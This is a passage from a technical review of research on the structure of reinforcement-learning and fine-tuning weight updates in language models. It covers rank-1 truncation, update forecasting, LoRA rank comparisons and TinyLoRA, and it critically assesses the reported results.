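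In another experiment, Ye and colleagues replaced the accumulated update with its rescaled top direction every 10 training steps and continued from there. They tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a number puzzle and with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on GSM8K. Training rewards were clearly lower than in ordinary GRPO, but test accuracy was only slightly lower. They take this to mean that the other directions mostly fit the training questions. The result is suggestive but needs repeating, since it comes from only two models on fairly narrow tasks.

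They also argue that the smaller directions must be systematic because the singular values after the first decline almost in a straight line. But the sorted singular values of a large square matrix of random numbers also decline almost linearly over most of their range, so the pattern is compatible with noise from sampling or rounding. Only tests such as the ones above can show whether the smaller directions have any effect.

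One direction is not enough in some language-model agents. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that when reinforcement learning was applied directly to a base model, the update needed rank 500 to match the untruncated version. In a two-stage procedure, the update from the first stage, which trains a model of the environment, tolerated truncation better. Reducing it to rank 1 lowered the final score on familiar tasks from 87.0 to 77.6, while reducing the second-stage update to rank 1 lowered the score to 43.8. A comparison with Cai and colleagues is fair only if the truncated updates have the same norm as the originals, because truncation alone makes an update much smaller.

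*Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning* (2026) uses the rescaled top direction of each matrix to transfer reasoning gains from a language model to one that also processes images. It treats rank 1 as an empirical rule and explicitly does not assume that one direction is the reasoning ability.

### Whether the update moves in a straight line

Cai and colleagues also claim that the top direction changes predictably during training. For each matrix, they took the output vector u₁ at successive checkpoints and fitted a linear relation between its coordinates and the model's accuracy. The average R² was 0.914, where 1 is a perfect fit, and MLP matrices generally fitted better than attention matrices. The fit alone is weak evidence because each vector has thousands of coordinates. When coordinates greatly outnumber checkpoints, the fitting method (partial least squares) can match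 almost any series of scores, even from random vectors.

A harder test is to forecast the final update from early checkpoints. The paper's method, AlphaRL, fits the relation on those checkpoints and computes the update that should give the final accuracy. On Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO, a forecast from the first 40% of training averaged 53.3% over six tests, compared with 46.3% for the 40% checkpoint itself and 53.4% for the full run. A forecast from the first 10% reached only 46.5%. With two other reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and RLOO, forecasts from 40% fell about 2 points short of the full run. As described, the method measures accuracy relative to the finished model, so the forecasts rely on a final score that would be unknown if training had stopped early.

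Wei and colleagues compared AlphaRL with RELEX, their own simpler method, which finds the main direction of change in each weight matrix over the early steps and continues along it at the same rate. They trained three models for 500 steps with GRPO and gave each method the first 15% or 20% of each run. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests.

| Model | Base | Full run | AlphaRL | Line through two checkpoints | RELEX |
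|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1 | 28.4 | 26.3 | 28.3 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 26.2 | 42.3 | 36.6 | 40.3 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 30.8 | 47.1 | 41.5 | 43.7 | 46.2 |

AlphaRL recovered 65% to 77% of the gap, less than in the original paper, but it used a shorter stretch of training. Drawing a straight line through the raw weights of two checkpoints did better, without SVD. Several of the tests are small competitions, so RELEX's leads of about one point over the full run mean little. Using 5 or 10 directions instead of one did not improve RELEX's forecasts.

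The distance travelled along RELEX's main direction grew almost linearly with the training step, with an R² above 0.98 for most matrices. A random walk would also produce a fairly straight line, because each position includes all the earlier steps. In a space of millions of dimensions, the same calculation would find one main direction with about 80% of the squared size and an R² of about 0.96. But continuing a random walk would not make a model better at mathematics, so the successful forecasts are much stronger evidence than the linear fit. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) also tests linearity by forecasting, using checkpoints of a model called DeepScaleR.

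### One direction per matrix or one for the whole model

The two papers use "rank 1" to mean different things. Cai and colleagues keep one input vector and one output vector for each matrix, which would be 224 pairs of vectors for Llama 3 8B.

Wei and colleagues flatten the change in a matrix at each step into a row, stack the rows for all the steps and decompose the stack. The main direction they find has as many entries as the matrix itself, and may have full rank when reshaped into a matrix. Their result therefore shows that each matrix changes in a steady direction over time, but not that the change has low rank.

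Training can follow a low-dimensional path through the space of all the weights even when the update to each matrix needs a high rank. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) reports this in small models that learn algorithms. Cutting the update to each matrix to rank 50 kept about 88% of its squared size but left the models performing at chance. They began to recover only at ranks of 80 to 100.

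Neither property implies that the whole model has a single direction for reasoning. In the space of all the weights, any update is trivially one direction, the line from the base model to the trained one. The claim is interesting only if separate training runs produce the same direction. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the updates of two reinforcement-learned models are nearly orthogonal in almost every layer. The two updates could still share a top direction. If this direction had 19.3% of the norm in both updates and everything else were unrelated, the cosine similarity would be only 0.04.

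Ye and colleagues more directly compared the top direction from full training with an adapter trained at rank 1 from the start. The cosine similarity between the two was also close to zero, although the output vectors were more similar than the input vectors. Several different rank-1 changes can probably produce similar gains.

### Updates that avoid the main directions of the original weights

Zhu and colleagues studied where updates lie relative to the original weights, W₀. They argue that RLVR avoids the *principal directions* of W₀, those with the largest singular values. The argument has four main steps:

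1. The model trains on its own answers, and the algorithms limit how far each step can change its output probabilities. Even without an explicit KL penalty, clipping the probability ratios has this effect.
2. If the outputs are sensitive to changes in the weights, a small change in the outputs implies a small change in the weights: ‖ΔW‖ ≤ √(2δ/μ), where δ is the permitted change and μ the minimum sensitivity.
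3. A small update cannot turn the principal directions far. By Wedin's theorem, the sine of the angle between the old and new top k directions is at most ‖ΔW‖₂ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁), where ‖ΔW‖₂ is the largest singular value of the update and the σ's are those of W₀. With an update of 0.01 and a gap of 2, the angle is below 0.3 degrees.
4. Changes along the principal directions disturb the outputs most, so a limited step goes mainly in other directions.

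Rounding then hides many of the smallest changes. The theorems in steps 2 and 3 limit only the size of the update, so they also apply to a small update along the principal directions. Only step 4 concerns which directions the update takes, and Zhu and colleagues support it with experiments because measuring the sensitivity directly would take too much computation.

Their account is compatible with one direction dominating the update, because it concerns the singular directions of the weight matrix rather than those of the update. Suppose W₀ stretches the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 1, and training adds 0.1 to the second factor. The update has rank 1, so one direction carries all of it. That direction is the weaker of the two in W₀, and the principal direction stays the same.

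In the models Zhu and colleagues examined, singular values and directions changed very little after reinforcement learning and much more after SFT. This was also true of two versions of Qwen3-14B with similar mathematics scores. Since SFT updates are far larger, the comparison is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning preserves the original structure than that it steers around it.

To test for steering, they rebuilt W₀ from its top singular directions and marked the largest entries as *principal weights*. Reinforcement learning changed fewer of these than expected by chance, and fewer still when they excluded weights that were small in W₀. Rounding would produce the same result, because large weights need larger updates before their stored values change.

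They also rotated matrices inside attention layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing the model's outputs. In the rotated layers, the overlap between the weights that training changed and those changed in a normal run dropped to chance, while it stayed high in the other layers. The location of the changes therefore depends on the starting weights. But a rotation also alters which weights are large, so this test does not separate the effect of geometry from that of rounding either.

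Training only selected weights gives more direct evidence. Zhu and colleagues trained a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 320 steps and averaged its scores on four mathematics tests. Training all weights gave 57.4%, training the half marked as principal gave 53.8%, and training the other half gave 55.4%. Training a selection of 74% of the weights, favouring small and non-principal ones, gave 56.2%, compared with 55.3% for a random selection of the same size. After 500 steps, the favoured selection gave 58.4% and the random one 56.9%. The choice of weights makes a modest difference, and random selection works nearly as well.

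Comparing LoRA with PiSSA, a variant that starts its adapter from the principal directions of W₀, tests the role of those directions without counting changed weights. At ranks of 8, 32 and 64, PiSSA had no clear advantage over ordinary LoRA, and at higher learning rates its training often collapsed earlier. *GCPO* (2026) accepts that updates lie mostly outside the principal directions over a whole run, but finds brief spikes of overlap at individual steps, often shortly before accuracy declines. Deliberately increasing the overlap lowered accuracy, and larger increases lowered it more.

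## Rank-1 adapters compared with full fine-tuning

Cai and colleagues produced their rank-1 updates by training every weight and then discarding most of the resulting change. A rank-1 adapter is restricted from the start. Each matrix gets only one input direction and one output direction, but training optimizes both under that restriction and also learns the size of the update, so no rescaling is needed afterwards. If the adapter scores as well as a fully fine-tuned model, a rank-1 solution exists and ordinary training can find it.

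### Reinforcement learning at rank 1

The best-known comparison is Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman and others at the AI company published in September 2025. They compared full fine-tuning with adapters of ranks from 1 to 512, using a scaled version of LoRA:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

The constant α was 32 throughout. Dividing by r makes the ranks comparable early in training. BA is a sum of r rank-1 terms that all start from the same random distribution, so the first training step changes each one by the same amount on average. Dividing by r turns the sum into an average, whose expected value does not depend on r. The early learning curves were so similar across ranks that the researchers worried a bug was making the software ignore the rank.

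They also tried a range of learning rates in every condition and compared the best results. The best rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so testing both at the same rate would put at least one at a disadvantage. They have no good explanation for this ratio. Their derivation predicts a ratio equal to the model's width divided by 2α, which would be 64 for a width of 4,096 and α = 32.

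The first reinforcement learning experiments trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on GSM8K and MATH. The researchers avoided Qwen models because Alibaba pre-trained them on data that improves their mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. They used a simple policy gradient method that, like GRPO, subtracts the mean reward of each group of answers from each answer's reward. At its best learning rate, LoRA matched the peak accuracy of full fine-tuning, even at rank 1, and it performed well over a wider range of learning rates than full fine-tuning did.

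A second set of experiments trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a larger collection of mostly harder problems, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. With the best learning rate for each condition, training progressed almost identically at every LoRA rank and in full fine-tuning. Results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME were also similar. With both methods, answers grew longer and the models learned to backtrack and check their work.

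Thinking Machines Lab presents these results as curves and claims only that rank-1 adapters match full fine-tuning to within the noise of reinforcement learning. A difference of a point or two could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Where low ranks fall behind in supervised fine-tuning

Low-rank adapters did less well in supervised fine-tuning. The researchers trained for one pass on Tulu 3, a set of instruction-following examples, and part of OpenThoughts3, a set of written reasoning, and measured the loss instead of test scores. High-rank adapters kept pace with full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters followed the same loss curve at first, then improved more slowly and fell behind. This happened sooner at lower ranks.

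Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, saw the same pattern when it fine-tuned a model to write clinical notes. Ranks 1 and 4 fell behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while rank 8 and above kept up. Each example had about 1,000 output tokens, so the 30,000 examples contained roughly 30 million.

Thinking Machines Lab attributes the contrast to the training signal, which carries far less information in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also makes less use of an adapter's directions. In *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained rank-16 adapters on eight Llama and Qwen models and tracked their effective rank, using a formula slightly different from the one above. With GRPO, the effective rank fell during training at every learning rate they tried. With supervised fine-tuning,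 it rose after about 25 steps at intermediate learning rates. Those rates also gave the best scores in the models that supervised fine-tuning improved.

To find the cause, Liu and colleagues turned supervised fine-tuning into GRPO one change at a time. First they replaced the given solutions with correct answers that the model itself had written, which made little difference. Then they subtracted the group's mean reward, so that wrong answers also contributed, with negative weight. The effective rank fell as it did in GRPO, and adding the rest of the algorithm changed little. By contrast, Mukherjee and colleagues found that training on the model's own answers was enough to leave most weights unchanged. Sparse updates and low effective rank may therefore have different causes.

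LoRA's performance also depends on which matrices have adapters. In supervised training, adapters on the attention matrices alone did clearly worse than adapters on the MLP matrices alone, even with the same number of trainable parameters (about 0.25 billion on Llama 3.1 8B). Adding attention adapters to MLP adapters gave no further benefit. Reinforcement learning on MATH gave the same ordering. Many earlier comparisons adapted only the attention matrices, following Hu and colleagues, and may therefore have underestimated LoRA.

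In training on 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank didn't help. The researchers suspect this is because a product of two matrices is harder to optimize than a single matrix.

### Results that conflict with rank-1 parity

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, conclude that rank 1 is too low for reinforcement learning. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 17,400 mathematics questions for 1,024 steps. They used the DAPO algorithm and a learning rate of 0.00001 for every method. The model's average score was 40.5% before training and 44.9% after full fine-tuning. With LoRA, it was 40.5% at rank 1, 42.3% at rank 8, 43.9% at rank 16 and 42.5% at rank 32.

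These averages do not match the six test scores printed beside them. The plain mean of the six scores is about 4 points below the published average for the untrained model and about 6 points below it for the trained models. By the plain mean, full fine-tuning raised the model's score by only 2.2 points, from 36.6% to 38.8%, while rank 32 left it at 36.6% and rank 1 lowered it to 34.5%.

An adapter of any rank can leave the model unchanged by keeping its update at zero, so too little capacity would explain a failure to improve but not a drop in score. Another method in the comparison, IA³, trains only a set of multipliers for the model's activations, and its published average was 18 points below the untrained model's. Yin and colleagues interpret such results as evidence that reinforcement learning needs a minimum number of trainable parameters, but unstable training or an unsuitable learning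 rate would explain them at least as well.

The shared learning rate is ten times a common choice for full fine-tuning, so by the tenfold rule it should suit LoRA in general. But it may have been too high for rank 1, since Thinking Machines Lab found that rank 1 works best with a lower rate than other ranks in supervised training. Yin and colleagues varied rank and learning rate separately, so they did not look for the best rate at rank 1.

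The reported adapter sizes raise another doubt. The rank-32 adapter has 1.55% as many parameters as the model. Parameter count is proportional to rank, so a rank-1 adapter on the same matrices should have about 0.048%, but the paper gives 0.0015%. Unless that figure is a misprint, the rank-1 adapter covered only a small part of the model.

DoRA scored highest on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with 46.6%. It trains the length of each column of the weight matrix separately from its direction, and uses a low-rank adapter only for the direction. DoRA has few trainable parameters, but rescaling the columns can produce a full-rank update. Its lead over ordinary LoRA was 4.1 points on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.2 points on the 7-billion-parameter version.

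Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026), in *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, also found that low ranks did poorly. They trained five models of up to 1.5 billion parameters with GRPO at ranks 8, 64 and 256, for about 300 steps each, the most that one GPU could complete in 24 hours. Rank 8 achieved little, while rank 256 improved the MATH500 scores of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and DeepScaleR but made Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-0.6B much worse. Khan and colleagues suggest that brief, noisy training damages models already tuned heavily for mathematics or reasoning.

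DeepScaleR also improved on competition problems, from 28.9% to 40.0% on the 2024 AIME and from 58.8% to 79.2% on AMC 23, another school competition. Training capped answers at 3,584 tokens, far fewer than in the model's earlier training, so DeepScaleR may just have learned to finish sooner. The paper attributes its gain on MATH500 more to adjustment to the reward than to new reasoning ability. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama 3.2 1B, each model's nine competition scores after training are all within 0.1 points of its scores before training. That would be surprising if the adapters had changed the models at all, so the evaluation may have run without them.

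The experiments have little bearing on rank 1 because they include neither a rank-1 adapter nor full fine-tuning. Each configuration was run with one random seed, and all used the same learning rate. The paper acknowledges that a lower learning rate or a different α might have prevented the collapses.

### High ranks can fail where low ranks succeed

The closest thing to a repeat of the DeepMath experiment supports rank 1. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on 5,399 of the hardest DeepMath problems, again scaling the adapter's update by α/r with α = 32. Rank 1 scored 79.3% and full fine-tuning 77.3%. The lead means little because full fine-tuning varied by about 7.6 points over three seeds, with an average of 73.2%.

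Only the higher ranks failed. Accuracy stayed between 76% and 79% up to rank 32, then fell to 73.1% at rank 64, 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256. Larger batches lowered accuracy further, as the results below show. Every run made one pass through the data, so a larger batch also meant fewer training steps.

| Method | Batch of 64 (674 steps) | Batch of 128 (337 steps) | Batch of 256 (168 steps) |
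|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 78.1% | 64.0% | 20.3% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 73.1% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 4.7% | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| DoRA, rank 16 | 84.0% | 67.6% | 22.5% |
| QuanTA | 84.0% | 72.2% | 65.8% |

QuanTA builds its update from a chain of small arrays, so it can reach a high rank with few parameters. Its success shows that a high-rank update is not harmful in itself. It also had 35 million trainable parameters, compared with 348 million for LoRA at rank 128.

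With a batch of 256, the adapters of rank 64 and above stayed near the bottom throughout training. They never started to learn, so "collapse" is not quite the right word for their failure. A second seed gave nearly the same results at ranks 64 and 256, which makes bad luck an unlikely explanation. Increasing the number of answers sampled per question to 16 did not help much, and rank 256 still reached only 6.6%.

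Thinking Machines Lab saw no collapse at rank 128 with the same base model. This is probably because Kazakov and Javat used one learning rate for all ranks. Every method collapsed when they kept the rate constant, so they had to raise it gradually at the start and lower it later, whereas Thinking Machines used constant rates without trouble. The shared rate was therefore probably close to the highest that training could tolerate, and the high ranks may have been the first to exceed the limit. Training rank 128 at several lower rates would test this. Kazakov and Javat accept that tuning each rank separately could move the boundary.

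LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on the study's one test outside mathematics. On Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles, LoRA at rank 8 scored 11.8% and full fine-tuning scored 19.1%. The comparison used a single seed and did not include rank 1, but it suggests that the mathematics results may not generalize.

The main differences between the four studies are as follows.

| Study | Starting model | Learning rate | Lowest rank tested | Result at that rank |
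|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Llama 3.1 8B base, Qwen3-8B-Base | Best of several for each condition | 1 | Matched full fine-tuning |
| Kazakov and Javat | Qwen3-8B-Base | Same for all ranks | 1 | 79.3%, compared with 77.3% for full fine-tuning |
| Yin and colleagues | Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | Same for all methods | 1 | 40.5%, compared with 44.9% for full fine-tuning |
| Khan and colleagues | Five models of up to 1.5B | Same for all ranks | 8 | Little improvement, no full fine-tuning |

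Rank 1 matched full fine-tuning in both studies of 8-billion-parameter base models on mathematics. The only direct failure of rank 1 was in a much smaller model that could already write long reasoning. Full fine-tuning improved that model by only a few points, so differences between ranks are hard to detect there. In *ETR* (2026), which rewards models for shorter reasoning, rank 16 averaged 65.0% across four tests, rank 32 68.0%, rank 64 67.8% and full fine-tuning 68.0%. One test accounted for more than half of the gap between rank 16 and full fine-tuning.

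### A rank-1 adapter trained on written reasoning

Ward and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train a rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They made five passes over 1,000 problems with reasoning and answers written by DeepSeek-R1. The adapter covered all seven large matrices in each of the model's 64 layers, and its parameter count was less than 0.03% of the model's.

The rank-1 adapter recovered 73% of the gap on the 2024 AIME, 86% on MATH500 and 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. It answered three fewer questions correctly than the fully fine-tuned model on the AIME, six fewer on MATH500 and two fewer on GPQA-Diamond.

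Full fine-tuning used the same 1,000 examples as the rank-1 adapter, so the result shows that the adapter can learn most of what full fine-tuning learns from a small dataset. It doesn't show that a rank-1 adapter could match DeepSeek-R1 or a model trained on far more reasoning data. The dataset has about 10 million tokens, and low-rank adapters tend to fall behind full fine-tuning only on larger datasets. Ward and colleagues expect models trained on more data to learn mechanisms their model lacks.

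### What the adapter responds to

A rank-1 adapter is unusually easy to inspect because it computes only one number, a · x, per matrix at each token. Over the whole model, that is 448 numbers per token, 192 in the MLP parts and 256 in the attention parts. Ward and colleagues call the source of each number a "component".

For each component, a language model described what the 64 passages from the training data with the strongest responses had in common and rated how clear the pattern was. It found a single clear meaning for 22% of the components. One responded to the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write before they reconsider a step. Others responded to single-letter variables in mathematics or to the numbers in the names of molecules.

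Ordinary MLP neurons in the original model had clear meanings about as often as the adapter components, so 22% is not remarkable in itself. However, the adapter components responded more often than those neurons did to mathematical symbols, problem instructions, answers and phrases typical of reasoning.

A component may lack a clear meaning because it responds to several unrelated things. Suppose that one component responds both to "Wait" and to chemical names, and another only to chemical names. The first is ambiguous by itself, but the two together tell the cases apart. A *sparse autoencoder* looks for such combinations. It is a small network that learns a large set of patterns and tries to rebuild each vector of activations from only a few of them:

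x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ, with most of the z's equal to zero

Here x holds the 448 numbers for one token, each d is a learned pattern across the components, and each z is the strength of that pattern at the token. Ward and colleagues allowed for 3,584 patterns, with about 16 active per token. Roughly 2,000 remained after they discarded those that were never active. The language model identified a clear meaning for 62% of these and a broad but consistent one for another 22%. Examples include "Hmm" in passages of reflection, the formula for the volume of a sphere, and the word "is" in mathematical definitions.

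The percentages come from a language model's judgements, and the authors suspect that such automatic descriptions often miss a feature's true role. The difference between 22% and 62% may also not be specific to the adapter, because a sparse autoencoder might improve the ratings of any 448 neurons by a similar amount. Training a sparse autoencoder on ordinary neurons from the same model would be a useful control.

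### Removing parts of the adapter

Ward and colleagues switched off single components after training to see which ones matter. The model's predictions changed most when the component was in layers 44 to 46 or layer 62. MLP components, particularly those on the gate matrix, had larger effects than attention components. The gate matrix controls how strongly each MLP neuron responds. The researchers then repeated the tests with all the MLP components or all the attention components switched off at once.

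| Test | Before training | Adapter without MLP part | Adapter without attention part | Whole adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 84.4% | 90.0% | 91.0% | 92.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.0% | 50.5% | 51.5% | 58.1% | 59.1% |

On MATH500, the MLP part alone kept 87% of the adapter's gain, and the attention part alone kept 13%. The MLP part also did better on the AIME, where the attention part alone left the model three questions below its original score. On GPQA-Diamond, each part alone lost most of the gain and their scores differed by only two questions, so the two parts evidently depend on each other there.

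These results do not show how well an adapter trained with only MLP components would do, because the two parts were trained together and each could depend on the other. Thinking Machines Lab trained MLP-only adapters in its own set-ups and found that they do about as well as adapters on all the matrices. Both kinds of evidence indicate that the MLP matrices matter more, at least in mathematics.

Ward and colleagues also used the adapter's directions as steering vectors to test whether they cause the behaviour they seem to represent. The results were inconclusive. Steering had a noticeable effect only at more than 50 times a component's normal strength, and the model then tended to backtrack, writing "Wait" and similar words. Steering this strong can cause behaviour that the direction would not produce at its usual strength. A component may respond to "Wait" without causing the model to reconsider,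 and its normal effect may also depend on many other components acting with it.

### Equal scores and equal solutions

Even when a rank-1 adapter matches the accuracy of full fine-tuning, full fine-tuning may not work through one direction per matrix, because many different changes to a model could give the same accuracy. Ye and colleagues found almost no similarity between a trained rank-1 adapter and the top direction of a fully trained update.

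Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, showed earlier that the two methods can change a model differently while scoring equally well. They compared the singular vectors of each weight matrix before and after supervised fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning, each of the largest directions closely resembled one from the original matrix. After LoRA, some of the largest directions resembled none of them. They call these *intruder dimensions*. Formally, a direction y of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder if

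maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

where the x's are the singular vectors of the original matrix and ε is a chosen threshold.

A low-rank adapter can add a large singular direction that is nearly perpendicular to all the original ones. Suppose the largest singular value of a matrix is 10 and the adapter adds a rank-1 term of size 12 in unrelated directions. The largest singular direction of the new matrix will then lie close to the adapter's output vector b. In a space of thousands of dimensions, b can be nearly perpendicular to all the original directions because it can have only a small component along each.

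The experiments covered RoBERTa, a small language model, on six classification tasks and Llama 2 7B on code and mathematics. Intruder dimensions appeared in the Llama models at ranks up to at least 256. They were absent from the mathematics model at rank 2,048 and almost always absent after full fine-tuning.

The difference affected what the models forgot. Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the largest intruder in each matrix and tested the models again. In a Llama 2 model with a rank-256 adapter trained on mathematics, cutting these directions to 30% of their size lowered test accuracy by 0.1% and removed a third of the forgetting that fine-tuning had caused. Shrinking original directions of similar size increased forgetting. The intruders therefore considerably harmed other abilities while contributing little to the new task, and accuracy on that task does not measure this harm.

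Despite its intruder dimensions, LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning after training on a single task, though high learning rates could reverse this. When the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, LoRA accumulated more intruder dimensions with each task and forgot earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did, with the most forgetting at low ranks.

Reinforcement learning may not produce intruders, because its updates are usually far smaller than those of supervised fine-tuning and a new direction has to be large to rank among the top ones. But models trained by reinforcement learning can also reach similar scores with different updates. Over three seeds, Kazakov and Javat measured average accuracies of 73.2% for full fine-tuning, 74.4% for DoRA and 75.1% for QuanTA. These differences were well within the variation between runs, yet the updates from DoRA and QuanTA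 had much higher effective ranks than those from full fine-tuning. LoRA at rank 8 scored about as well, and its updates had an effective rank of only 4.7.

Effective rank did not predict failure either. The rank-256 adapter that scored 2.3% had an effective rank of 18.0, compared with 13.8 for the rank-64 adapter that scored 73.1%. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many directions an update uses, and vice versa.

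The same caution applies to the patterns that Ward and colleagues found in their rank-1 adapter. The adapter gained most of the improvement from 1,000 examples, but the fully fine-tuned model may have gained it in a different way. Researchers could check this by removing the adapter's output directions from the full update and repeating the tests. If the scores barely changed, full fine-tuning would not depend on those directions.

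## Adapters of one to a few hundred parameters

Rank-1 LoRA still has about 3 million trainable parameters for Llama 3 8B, because every matrix has its own pair of long vectors. *TinyLoRA*, a method from Morris and colleagues, trains far fewer. It fixes in advance the directions in which each matrix can change, so training only sets how far to move along them.

### LoRA-XS

TinyLoRA extends an earlier method. Bałazy, Banaei and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-XS*, took the adapter's directions from the original weights. They decompose each matrix W by SVD and keep the r largest terms, which stay frozen:

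W ≈ UΣVᵀ

The columns of V and U are the r input and output directions, and Σ holds the singular values. Training adjusts only a small r × r matrix R:

W' = W + UΣRVᵀ

For an input x, Vᵀx gives the components of x along the r input directions. R mixes these r numbers, Σ rescales them, and U turns them into an output vector. R has r² entries regardless of the size of W. Storing only R cuts the file for rank-16 adapters on two matrices per layer of GPT-3 from 144 megabytes to about 96 kilobytes.

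At r = 1, R is a single number ρ and the update is ρσ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, so training can only multiply the largest singular value of W by 1 + ρ.

Bałazy and colleagues justify using the original directions in three steps:

1. The best r directions for an adapter are the top singular directions of the average gradient during fine-tuning, by the Eckart–Young theorem.
2. Gradients during fine-tuning should resemble those late in pre-training, because the tasks are similar.
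3. The weights are roughly the sum of past gradients, so their top singular directions can stand in for those of the gradient.

The third step is the weakest, because the average gradient should be small by the end of pre-training. In experiments on small language models, the original directions worked better than random ones on several tasks, but not on sentiment classification.

Zhu and colleagues argue that unrestricted training with reinforcement learning mostly avoids these directions. If they are right, the directions are an odd choice for LoRA-XS and TinyLoRA in reinforcement learning, since these adapters can change the model only through them. If the small adapters do raise scores, they probably change the model differently from full fine-tuning.

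### TinyLoRA

Even at r = 1, LoRA-XS needs one number per matrix. TinyLoRA reduces this further by building R from fixed random matrices:

R = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ

Each P is an r × r matrix of random numbers that never changes. Training learns only the u numbers in the vector v. Suppose that r is 2, u is 1, the two singular values are 10 and 6, and training sets v to 0.1:

```
P =   0.5  -1.2        0.1 × ΣP =   0.50  -1.20
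      0.8   0.3                     0.48   0.18
```

An input of length 1 along the first input direction then adds 0.50 times the first output direction and 0.48 times the second. Doubling v doubles all four entries, but training cannot change the ratios between them.

Several matrices can also share the same v, while each keeps its own random P. If every matrix shares a single number, training can only move the model's weights along one line, and the random draws determine its direction. TinyLoRA therefore has fewer trainable numbers than a rank-1 adapter, but its updates can have a higher rank. Morris and colleagues use r = 2 in their main experiments, so each matrix's update can have rank 2.

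The number of trainable parameters is u times the number of groups of matrices that share a vector. Qwen2.5-7B has 196 large matrices, seven in each of its 28 layers, so one number per matrix gives 196 parameters. If every 16 consecutive matrices share a number, the 12 full groups and one group of four give 13 parameters. Morris and colleagues' other adapter sizes fit this rule. *BoostLoRA* (2026) counts 252 matrices in Qwen2.5-3B, so groups of 16 would give 16 parameters, which matches one of the adapters for that model.

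### Results on GSM8K

The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes in bfloat16. Morris and colleagues trained such adapters on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using GRPO and supervised fine-tuning separately, and obtained the following GSM8K scores.

| Trainable parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Training a single parameter with reinforcement learning gave about 82%. The paper reports its main result, for 13 parameters, as 91% in the abstract but 94.7% in a later passage.

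With 13 parameters, supervised fine-tuning gained about half as much as reinforcement learning, and adding another 107 parameters hardly helped. Morris and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning, perhaps because written solutions contain many details that don't affect whether the answer is right.

### The untrained score

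The 15-point gain at 13 parameters depends on using the 76% baseline. Morris and colleagues also give a baseline of 88.2% for this model, in their wider comparison across six tests, and the gain over that baseline is 3.6 points.

They took this second baseline and the full fine-tuning scores from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025). But Zeng and colleagues trained only base models, and their 88.2% is for Qwen2.5-7B without instruction tuning. The instruction-tuned version usually scores higher, and its developers report 91.6% in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024).

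An independent study of TinyLoRA, *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026), supports this reading. The study tested both versions with *greedy decoding*, where the model always picks the most probable next token, and with *sampling*, where it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Source | Model | Untrained GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, GSM8K experiment | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76% |
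| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B base | 88.2% (greedy) |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B base | 88.0% (greedy), 64.9% (sampling) |
| *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 91.6% |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 91.7% (greedy), 90.9% (sampling) |

Morris and colleagues say they trained the instruction-tuned model. If so, their 13-parameter adapter only brought it to the score that others measured without any adapter. The gain is real if they actually trained the base model and mislabeled it. A baseline of 76% would be plausible for the base model, since it falls between that model's scores with sampling and with greedy decoding.

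The prompt, a strict answer format or a short length limit could also explain the low baseline. The paper's experiments on smaller models show a similar gap. With about 100 trained parameters, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct averaged 74% on GSM8K over three runs, although its developers report 86.7% without this training. The test conditions evidently lowered the model's score, and some or all of the adapter's gain may come from adjusting to them.

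### Gap recovered on six tests

The wider comparison adds five collections of hard problems: MATH500, the 2024 AIME, AMC 23, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. The adapters recover the following shares of the gap in the six-test average, measured against the scores from Zeng and colleagues.

| Model, as labelled by Morris and colleagues | Trainable parameters | Gap recovered |
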